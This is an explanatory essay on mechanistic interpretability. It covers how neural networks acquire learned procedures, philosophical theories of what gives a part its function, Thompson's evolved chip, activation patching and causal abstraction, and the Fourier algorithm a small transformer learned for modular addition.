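# Explaining the reasoning procedures that AI systems learn when their function is not understood

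## What does it mean that nobody knows the function of a learned procedure?

A learned procedure is a computation that an AI system develops during training, without any person specifying it. Most current AI systems, from chatbots to programs that read X-rays, are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on many stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, which also determines how the system does its task. Anyone who wants to know how a network translates a sentence therefore has to study the network after it is trained. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

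The function of a procedure, or of a part of one, is what it is for, or what it contributes to the system it belongs to. This differs from the mathematical sense of the word, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, though philosophers disagree about why. For most parts of most trained networks, nobody can yet say which effects are the part's function and which are side effects.

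### How training produces a procedure

Training starts with a network whose weights are random and a measure of how wrong its outputs are, called the error. The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and *w* starts at 1, the output is 2. If the right answer is 6, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error as *w* changes, here −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the error. The training program raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. Now *w* is 1.8, the output is 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. More steps of the same kind bring *w* close to 3.

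This is gradient descent. Training a large network differs mainly in scale, since the program adjusts millions or billions of weights at once, over a huge number of examples. No step specifies a method for doing the task, so any weights that lower the score are acceptable.

Designers make many decisions before training. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists the usual ones: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, how the units connect, the error score, and the learning algorithm with its settings. The list does not include the structure that then forms in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

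The parts themselves are simple. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the numbers from the previous one. The numbers a network produces internally while processing an input are called its activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

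A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is large when the actual next token had a low probability. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token. Attention and blocks of neurons both add to these lists. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so in "The Colosseum is in" the list for "in" can receive information from "Colosseum". Blocks of neurons then process each position separately. Barez and colleagues write the running list at any depth in the model as the starting list plus everything that attention and the neuron blocks have added so far. This additive form is a large part of why researchers find it feasible to study transformers at all.

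### Three kinds of ignorance

People can lack knowledge of what a part is for. OpenAI trained the image model CLIP to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers later noticed that they could stick a paper label reading "phone" on an apple and CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Looking inside, they found neurons that respond both to images and to written words. As Kästner and Crook point out, ordinary reliability testing had given no warning of the mistake, and once researchers knew about the neurons the mistake was easy to explain and predict. The neurons had been there all along, with every weight on file. (Many neurons are harder to read than these, because they respond to several things that look unrelated.)

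People can also be unaware of how a procedure reaches its output even when they understand the task. For example, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers knew every correct answer in advance, and a person would add the numbers and start again past twelve. The network instead learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers using waves. According to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

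Someone can also know every step of a procedure without knowing why its answers are right. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up for the camera. Even someone who had traced such a model completely, from the pixels through a finger detector to the label "fish", would need a fact from outside the network to explain its success. They would need to know that people who catch a big fish like to be photographed with it. From that fact, they could also predict that the model will fail on fish in the water. Protein structure is a harder case. Networks can predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence, which people cannot do, so the networks may rely on a regularity that no biologist has stated.

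### Why knowing every number does not help much

Anyone who has the weights can recompute every activation, so none of this comes from a lack of access. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the field as a reversal of the natural sciences. Interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any part at any moment, but they still struggle to understand it.

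A network small enough to write in two lines shows how this can be. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1:

- first neuron: max(0, *a* + *b*); second neuron: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- output: first neuron − 2 × second neuron

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. All of the arithmetic is visible. If the network controls a staircase light with a switch on each floor, the second neuron has an obvious job, which is to turn the light off when both switches are up. If the inputs come from two smoke detectors instead, and the output sounds an alarm, the same neuron with the same weights turns the alarm off when both detectors find smoke.

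The training history could differ too. If the two detectors never fired together in the training examples, the second neuron stayed at 0 throughout training. The slope of the error with respect to its weights was therefore zero, so gradient descent never changed them, and the −2 is left over from the random starting values. The neuron then has a function in the stairwell but is an accident in the alarm, even though the weights are identical. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the task, the training examples, or both. These are easy to supply for this toy network. In a large language model, the task is "predict the next token" and the examples are a large part of everything people have written, which barely narrows down the function of any one neuron.

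### Intervention, ablation and patching

To learn what parts do, researchers use *interventions*, deliberately changing an activation or a part and recording how the output changes.

An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a part or replaces its activation with an uninformative value, commonly zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average activation over a dataset slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation is imprecise with either value. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating an activation will disturb the output if it mattered for any of these, so the disturbance alone doesn't show which one.

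*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for each layer. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift points to parts of the model that deal with the landmark. If the saved run used the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the test would pick out parts that track the language.

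When researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to find which parts matter, the result depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention component carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If a researcher copies either part's activations from a run on random words into the good run, the model no longer answers "Prize", so both parts look necessary. When the copying goes the other way, from the good run into the run on random words, only the neuron restores "Prize". The attention component cannot do it alone, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would miss the attention component. Disabling a part can also understate its importance, because some models contain attention components that take over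 when the usual one is disabled.

An intervention therefore establishes that a part affects an output, on the inputs and in the direction tested. That isn't enough to establish what the part is for, a problem that predates today's networks.

### Thompson's chip

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, described an electronic circuit that nobody designed. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings. He wanted a corner of 10 × 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits, to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but he allowed no clock and no components off the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task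 could not be done.

The method was artificial evolution. Thompson's program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each onto the real chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was

score = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (summed output for 1 kHz) − *k*₂ × (summed output for 10 kHz) |

with the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set so that a circuit which merely passed its input through would earn nothing. The program kept the best string, bred the other 49 from high scorers with a few random changes each, and repeated this for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. So what Thompson selected for was a difference in average output voltage between two tones, and nothing else. The best of the initial circuits put out a constant 5 volts. By around generation 4,100 the best circuit looked flawless on the oscilloscope.

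To find the working parts, Thompson ran what people who study neural networks would now call an ablation. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and left the clamp in place if the score did not drop. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time, but clamping them all caused obvious damage, so Thompson ended up watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Thirty-two cells remained that he could not clamp without hurting performance.

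Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet clamping it still severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, interactions that digital designers try to prevent. The circuit also began to make errors outside the range of about 10°C that the chip had gone through during evolution. When he loaded the winning configuration onto another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

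Thompson later returned to the circuit with Paul Layzell, and they worked out much of how it functioned. They found that the cells without a path to the output sat next to the wires that carried the most time-sensitive signals. Changing the delays on those wires in a simulation had much the same effect as tampering with the cells, so the cells were making fine adjustments to the timing. They also explained how most of the circuit turned a brief burst of oscillation into a steady output.

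The researchers could not explain how the core of the circuit worked. The circuit makes its decision within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each input pulse, based on the pulse's length. During the pulse, every part they could check was inactive, power consumption fell to its resting level, and a detector built to catch very short signals found none. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that charge slowly built up somewhere in the silicon, but they said they could not be sure.

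Thompson and Layzell were able to address one practical concern about the circuit without knowing how it measured time. An engineer might worry that such an odd circuit would run well for months and then drift into some other behaviour. They showed that every high half-cycle of the input resets the whole circuit to the same state, which makes slow drift of that kind very unlikely.

The parallel with neural networks is limited to how the systems came about. In both cases, a process tested whole systems against a score and set no requirements for the individual parts. But a network has no counterpart to a stray electromagnetic field, because it is arithmetic, and a researcher can list every connection through which one part influences another.

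### The missing author

Working out what a learned procedure does can look like the same problem as working out what each routine does in an old, inherited program with no manual or comments. Sharkey and colleagues note that reverse engineering follows the same steps for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: taking it apart, proposing a role for each component, and testing the proposals.

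Unlike a learned procedure, the software had an author. Thompson describes how human designers cope with complexity by breaking a system into parts that they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and building upwards from there. An analyst of old code can count on finding traces of this. Old code has its accidents too, such as routines that no one needs any more, but somebody wrote each of them to do something. Each routine therefore had a purpose, even if nobody alive remembers it, and a bug is a departure from that purpose.

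The designers' intentions for a trained network extend only to its architecture and error score. They intended the network as a whole to predict text, but had no particular function in mind for any individual neuron. The divisions they built in don't help much to identify functions either, since Sharkey and colleagues report that what a network has learned does not split cleanly along neurons, attention components or layers. Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should treat complex AI systems less like technical artefacts and more like organisms, and look for the working parts by experiment. This is reasonable advice, but it assumes that there are distinct working parts to find, which researchers also need to establish because nobody divided the system into such parts.

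## What would count as explaining such a procedure?

Every output of a neural network already has one complete explanation. It is a trace, a list of every calculation that the network performed on that input. For the two-neuron network that controls the staircase light, with both switches up, the trace is short:

- first neuron: max(0, 1 + 1) = 2
- second neuron: max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1
- output: 2 − 2 × 1 = 0

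Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they think it is usually a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For a large language model, the trace of a single token would be billions of lines long.

Besides being too long, the trace covers only one input, so finding out what would have happened with one switch down means running the network again and reading another trace. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat explaining something as finding what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened under other conditions. A trace lists every step without showing which ones mattered.

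Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. One equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions, and someone who has them can also predict where the pendulum will be tomorrow. But they add that compression isn't enough. Somebody must also be able to use the shorter description, and zipping a file makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

### Marr's three levels

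David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing machine answers questions at three levels:

- **Computational:** What is the goal of the computation, and why is this computation appropriate to it?
- **Algorithmic:** How does the machine represent its input and output, and what steps lead from one to the other?
- **Implementation:** How does some physical material carry out those steps?

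The staircase network can be explained at each level. Its goal is to let a person at either end of the stairs change the light. Lighting the lamp when exactly one switch is up achieves this, because flipping either switch always changes the output. The algorithm counts the switches that are up and cancels the count if it is two. A chip implements this with multiplication and addition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers know essentially everything about neural networks at the implementation level. For the network that learned modular addition, researchers also knew the goal and lacked only the algorithm. When nobody knows what a procedure is for, part of the computational level is missing as well. Researchers can still find out, at least roughly, *what* the procedure computes by running it on many inputs, but they can't learn from a table of outputs *why* that would be the right thing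 to compute. For example, the staircase network would give the same four outputs in the smoke alarm.

Not knowing the task also makes the algorithm harder to describe. "Count the switches that are up" is a better description than "add two voltages" only because switches matter to the task. A researcher who doesn't know the task has to guess which quantities inside the network are worth naming.

In philosophy of science, a *causal-mechanistic explanation* describes a system's parts, how they are organised and how they interact, following the process from cause to effect without gaps. The law "all metals expand when heated" can explain why a hot rod grows, but a mechanistic explanation describes how its atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal-mechanistic explanations, which they contrast with *telic* explanations,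 which appeal to a purpose, as in "the heart exists to pump blood". Their definition seems to exclude what a part is for. I doubt that researchers can keep this out, because even a mechanical description of the heart focuses on the chambers, valves and muscles that help it pump, and omits the sound it makes.

### What gives a part its function

One answer is that a component's function is whatever its designer intended it to do. Suppose an electrician writes the staircase network by hand and includes the second neuron to turn the light off when both switches are up. That would be the neuron's function even if she mistyped a weight and it never worked. In a trained network, no designer had such intentions for the individual neurons.

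People can also give a thing a function by using it. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagines a sundial that nobody made. A stone fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and local people told the time by its shadow for centuries. He allows that telling the time may be the stone's function, but the stone is not there because it casts a shadow. Similarly, if engineers found a neuron in a network that responds to French text and connected it to a language menu, the neuron would have a function for them, but that function would not explain why training produced it.

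Cummins's own account leaves origins out altogether. He starts from something that the whole system can do, and explains it by breaking it down into simpler things that the parts can do. On his definition, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of how *s* manages to do G, if two conditions hold:

- *x* is capable of doing F in *s*
- the analysis adequately explains how *s* does G, partly by appealing to *x*'s capacity to do F

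A worker on an assembly line does many things, but her function is whichever of them we need to explain the line's output. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump when we are analyzing how blood carries food and oxygen. Cummins accepts that the heart's thumping could have a function too, if a psychologist needed the sound to explain some mental disposition.

Philosophers call this the *causal-role* account. It suits interpretability research because researchers can apply it to a network with no known history. But they must choose which capacity to explain. If they choose "sound when exactly one detector fires", the second neuron has the function of silencing the alarm, but if they choose "warn people of a fire", it has no function, because no adequate explanation of that capacity relies on it. When the network's purpose is unknown, nothing in the network determines which capacity to choose.

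Cummins knew that his definition could let in trivial analyses. Every part of the circulatory system makes some noise, and together they make the body's "circulatory noise", but this hardly deserves to be called functional analysis. He proposed that an analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when their organisation is more complex. "Each neuron nudges the prediction a little" does badly by this standard. A complete wiring diagram of a language model does very well, since the parts only multiply and add while their organisation is extremely complex, but nobody would learn much from reading one. The diagram lacks intermediate levels like the organs and tissues that biologists describe between an organism and its cells.

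The remaining account, the *selected-effects* account, again relies on history. It defines a part's function as the effect for which a selection process favoured that part. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a forerunner in 1973, and Ruth Millikan developed a version in the 1980s. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) gives the example of zebra stripes, which some biologists think evolved because they deter biting flies. If so, deterring flies is a function of the stripes, but entertaining tourists is not. The account also explains why zebras have stripes, and it allows a trait to have a function that it can no longer perform.

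Millikan's version applies to things that get copied, as genes do. Garson argues that this requirement is arbitrary, and that to have a function, it is enough for something to persist *instead of* its rivals because of what it does. His main example is the connections between brain cells. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If both eyes are covered, the cells keep responding to both. Disuse alone therefore can't explain the loss, and neuroscientists inferred that active connections displace idle ones. Garson concludes that the function of the surviving connections is to carry visual information, because they survived by doing so.

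### Does gradient descent select anything?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) applies the selected-effects account to language models. It describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing error. Whether this is right depends on what counts as selection.

Garson argues that functions arise only in a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness has no function, because one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's. He says that Hebb's rule, by which a connection strengthens when one brain cell often activates another, creates no functions on its own because the connections don't compete. Gradient descent looks similar at first, since it adjusts all the weights and discards none.

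The weights do affect one another, though. Take the one-weight network that learned to turn 2 into 6, and add a second weight, so that the output is 2*w*₁ + 2*w*₂. Training stops changing the weights once they add up to 3. If both start at 0, each rises to 1.5. If *w*₁ starts at 2.9 and *w*₂ at 0, *w*₂ rises only to 0.05, because the sum is already close to 3. This effect is weaker than the competition in the kitten's brain. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likewise treats the random starting weights as the variation on which selection acts, with gradient descent strengthening the useful patterns among them.

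Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, drops the requirement for a population. He requires only that a system varies randomly, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each new state resembles recent ones. He illustrates the process with a combination lock of 23 letters. At one guess per second, random guessing would take about 10²⁵ years to open it, but keeping each correct letter cuts the time to about ten minutes. He argues that gradient descent meets his conditions because it uses random batches of examples, takes large steps when the error is large, and keeps its steps small enough to preserve earlier progress. He includes gradient descent mostly to stimulate ideas.

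However, persistence alone can't give a part its function. The smoke alarm's leftover weight of −2 never changed in training because it did nothing. A useful test has to depend on why a weight kept its value, as Garson's does.

The usual disanalogy with natural selection concerns where variation comes from. Mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, while gradient descent calculates which small change would reduce the error and makes that change. Arthur admits this and compares it to selective breeding. A mathematical result makes the difference look smaller. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network that receives small random mutations, each accepted or rejected with a probability that depends on the error. Averaged over many runs, the weights follow the same path as under gradient descent,

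rate of change of the weights = −α × (slope of the error),

where α is βσ²/2, σ is the typical size of a mutation, and β sets how strongly the error affects acceptance. Blind trial and error and following the slope can therefore lead to the same place, without a population.

Gradient descent still differs from natural selection in two ways. Its rejected variants never exist, since the program works out from the slope what they would have done. It also calculates a separate slope for every weight, whereas natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a harmful gene can spread alongside a helpful one. The second difference favours the selected-effects account, because the slope measures how a weight affects the error and the program uses it to adjust the weight. The weight's effect therefore helps to explain its value, which is the link the account needs, even if Garson's requirement of competition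 is only loosely met.

The account is harder to apply than to defend, partly because the finished weights don't record which effects shaped them. A researcher therefore needs the training examples, and preferably copies of the network saved during training. Even a full history may not settle what the function is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor: if all flies, and only flies, are small, dark flying things, evolution can't have favoured detecting one over the other. The same problem arises for the image model that identified fish by anglers' fingers. If every training photograph of a certain fish showed fingers and no others did, then "detects fingers" and "detects that fish" fit the training history equally well.

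### Useless, harmful and broken parts

The accounts mostly agree that a part that does nothing has no function. No designer intended it, no explanation of the network's abilities needs it, and none of its effects guided training. But removing a part and seeing no change is not enough to show that it is useless. Cummins gives the example of a person who loses the left kidney. The right one will clear the blood, but the left one still had that function before it was lost. The same is true of attention components with a backup that takes over when researchers disable them.

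The selected-effects and causal-role accounts treat harmful parts differently. CLIP's neurons for written words helped it match pictures to text during training, but they also cause it to misidentify an apple with a paper label on it. On the selected-effects account, the neurons' function is to respond to words, and the mistake is a side effect. On the causal-role account, their function depends on which capacity is being explained, so a researcher explaining the mistake can say that their function is to carry the word written on the label. Saying that a part has a function does not imply approval on either account. A part that helps a model reproduce somebody's private address may have lowered the error in training, in which case reproducing the address is its function on the selected-effects account, even if people object.

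A malfunction is different because the part fails to do what it is for. If a memory fault changes the −2 in the staircase network to +2, the output with both switches up becomes 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the light stays on. On the selected-effects account, the connection still has the function of cancelling the count but no longer performs it. The same is true on the designer's account if the network was written by hand. Cummins's definition doesn't allow this, since it requires a part to be capable of performing its function, so a connection that can no longer cancel the count no longer has that function. He notes that when people speak of the function of a device that can't perform it, they are talking about what someone intended.

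CLIP's mistake about the apple involved no malfunction of this kind. Its weights were intact, and its neurons responded to a written word as they had in training. Most mistakes by trained networks are probably like this, since stored weights don't wear out as organs do. Whether the fish model malfunctions depends on how Fodor's problem is resolved. If the model misses a fish in the water, the part responsible is working properly if its function is to detect fingers, but failing if its function is to detect fish. Finding that every part works as training left it is therefore no evidence that the model's answer is right.

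### Causal abstraction

Researchers need to say precisely when a simple algorithm describes what a large network does. Matching outputs isn't enough, because a network that adds three numbers could add *x* and *y* first or *y* and *z* first and get the same total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match the network's.

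Causal abstraction turns this into a test. It compares two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules that determine their values. One is the network, with its activations as variables. The other is a simpler model that a researcher proposes. A mapping links them, and it has two parts: τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. Geiger and colleagues require that, for every intervention *i* in the chosen set,

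τ(result of running the network under *i*) = result of running the simple model under ω(*i*).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model.

Suppose the proposed algorithm computes S = *x* + *y* and then outputs S + *z*, and the researcher thinks that one neuron holds S. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves that neuron's activation, and inserts it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the neuron holds S, its value is now 9 while *z* is still 3, so under the proposed algorithm the output should change from 6 to 12. This technique is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention.

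An output of 12 shows that the neuron does not hold only *x*, which would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. But the neuron could still hold *y* + *z*, which would give 1 + 11 = 12. To distinguish *x* + *y* from *y* + *z*, researchers can instead insert the saved activation from a run on (4, 5, 0). The output is again 12 if the neuron holds *x* + *y*, but it stays at 6 if the neuron holds *y* + *z*, because the inserted value is then 5. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have to choose inputs for which rival algorithms would give different outputs after the swap.

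The mapping matters as much as the algorithm. Consider a network with these two neurons:

- *h*₁ = *x* + *y* + 2*z*
- *h*₂ = *x* + *y*
- output = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2

It also computes *x* + *y* + *z*, and *h*₂ appears to store S. On (1, 2, 3), *h*₁ is 9 and *h*₂ is 3. Replacing *h*₂ with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), gives (9 + 9) / 2 = 9, but the algorithm gives 12. The swap fails because *h*₁ also contains *x* + *y* and still has the old value. The researcher can instead define S as *h*₂ and *z* as (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / 2. Setting S to 9 while keeping *z* at 3 then changes both neurons, to *h*₁ = 15 and *h*₂ = 9, and the output is 12. Geiger and colleagues use the term "translation" for this kind of redescription, which divides the same activations into different variables without losing information.

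They also work through a case in which the simple model leaves things out. A circuit of seven variables checks whether two inputs match, whether another two match, and whether those two answers match each other. It is an abstraction of a network with thirteen variables. Each of the circuit's intermediate answers corresponds to a pair of neurons and is "yes" when their activations are equal. A layer of four neurons corresponds to nothing in the circuit. Unlike a trace, the abstraction compresses the network, and it still predicts the effects of the permitted interventions.

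Many different algorithms fit the same network if there are few enough restrictions on the mapping. A successful abstraction supplies Marr's algorithmic level and gives causal roles a precise form, but it doesn't show what the algorithm is for. For example, S = *x* + *y* could be the running total of a shopping bill or of a game of dice.

### Does an explanation have to be understandable?

Some philosophers hold the *ontic* view that an explanation consists of the real things and processes that produced an event, whether or not anyone understands them. On the *epistemic* view, an explanation has to make the event understandable or predictable to somebody, and it may simplify to do so, as physics teachers do when they ignore friction.

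Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with the ontic view when they define their field, and rule out explanations that rely on things that don't exist. Their example is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether, a substance physicists once believed in, pushed a bottle into it. This is false, even though it is easy to follow and gives a cause at every step. They also say that the best explanation depends on who wants it, what concepts that person already has, and what they plan to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

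These positions are compatible if they answer different questions. An explanation's correctness depends on the network, and causal abstraction offers a way to check it, while its usefulness depends on the reader. The trace passes this check perfectly but helps almost nobody, so people must want more than correctness from an explanation. They also want to predict mistakes, as the discovery of CLIP's word-reading neurons allowed.

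The harder disagreement is over whether a useful explanation always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training examples. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false. On a strict ontic view, a network whose algorithms people couldn't understand would still have an explanation, but no person could use it.

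## How is an algorithm recovered from the weights of a small network?

The best-known example is a small transformer that learned to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm it had learned, then checked their account by altering the network.

### A network that learned late

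The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, and gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. Its prediction is the answer with the highest score. The network has one layer, with four attention components (called heads) and 512 neurons, and it represents each token as a list of 128 numbers. In total, it has roughly 226,000 weights.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. Each of the 40,000 training steps used every training question. They also applied *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so that only weights that keep reducing the error stay large.

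By about step 1,400, the network had memorised the training questions, but its accuracy on unseen questions was still low. There was no visible change until around step 10,000, when that accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called *grokking*. The network could now answer almost 9,000 questions it had never seen, so it must have been doing something other than looking up stored answers.

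### Waves in the weights

The network first looks up each number in a table of weights called the embedding, which holds 128 values for every number from 0 to 112. Each column of the table therefore has 113 values. They look irregular, but a Fourier transform can rewrite any column as a sum of waves, each completing a whole number of cycles, from 1 to 56, over the 113 numbers.

Nanda and colleagues found that the table contained only six frequencies in substantial amounts, whereas a random table would contain all 56 in similar amounts. Later parts of the network used just five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the researchers plotted one neuron's activation for every possible question, it rose and fell at frequency 42. One attention head varied at frequency 35.

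Waves suit this task because a wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 113 steps has the same height at 0 and at 113, so it wraps around as the addition does. But finding waves in the weights doesn't show how the network uses them to add.

### Adding by rotation

The cosine and sine of an angle are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For frequency *k*, the network places the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. To add two numbers, it needs to add their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the wrapping. Because the network holds coordinates and not angles, it has to use two identities from school trigonometry:

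- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then scores every possible answer *c* with a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

The arithmetic is easy to follow for 3 + 4 modulo 5, with one frequency and *w* = 2π/5, or 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The first two identities give

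- cosine of the sum: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81
- sine of the sum: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

These are the coordinates of 144°, which is where the number 2 sits. The scores, cos(2π(7 − *c*)/5), are:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, which is right, and at no point did the calculation subtract 5.

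The identities require multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it carries by a strength that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that formed such products, each at a single frequency. The other two mostly made the embedding's waves larger.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With modulus 5, the correct answer scores 1 and the next-highest score is about 0.31. With modulus 113 and frequency 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network could widen this gap by multiplying all its scores by several thousand, but that would take large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

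Choosing another frequency only moves the problem. At frequency 14, the immediate neighbours drop to 0.71, but answers that are off by 8 now score 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly one full turn of 113. Since 113 is prime, every frequency produces the same set of scores in a different order. Different frequencies therefore have different near misses, and the network can add their scores together:

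| Frequency | Correct answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 3 | −0.41 | 1.30 |

Frequencies 14 and 35 together rule out the answer that is off by 8, but they barely separate the answer that is off by 16 from the correct one. Frequency 52 separates those two. With all five frequencies, the correct answer's total is well above every other answer's.

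### Checking the account

So far this is a plausible story about how a network might add. Nanda and colleagues compared it with the actual network in several ways. They combined the neurons' activations in the proportions that the network uses to produce the cosine part of its scores at frequency 14. The result was mostly

44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

The first identity requires equal amounts with opposite signs, and the network's amounts come very close to this. Across the five frequencies, single terms of the predicted form explained 93% to 98% of the variation in these combinations. A sum of five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's final scores.

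They then used ablations. The intact network's error on the test questions was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 4.7 for assigning equal probability to each of the 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Error afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five frequencies | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
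| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the terms for the five frequencies in the final scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also raised the error substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five frequencies cut the error by 70%, so the discarded terms were mostly noise. If the network had depended on something the account left out, the error should have risen.

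The account is less complete in the middle of the network. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' recorded activations, so the formulas describe what most neurons compute but are not derived from the weights. They excluded 79 neurons because the formulas did not fit them well enough. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which studies sums of up to five numbers, accepts that transformers use Fourier features for this task but says that how they do it is still difficult to understand fully in theory. Later researchers have used analyses of this kind to prove bounds on a network's accuracy, which requires more than showing that formulas fit the activations well.

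### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back through training and see when the algorithm appeared. They measured the error when they kept only the five frequencies in the network's scores, and the error on the *training* questions when they removed only those frequencies. The second measure shows how well the network could do from memory.

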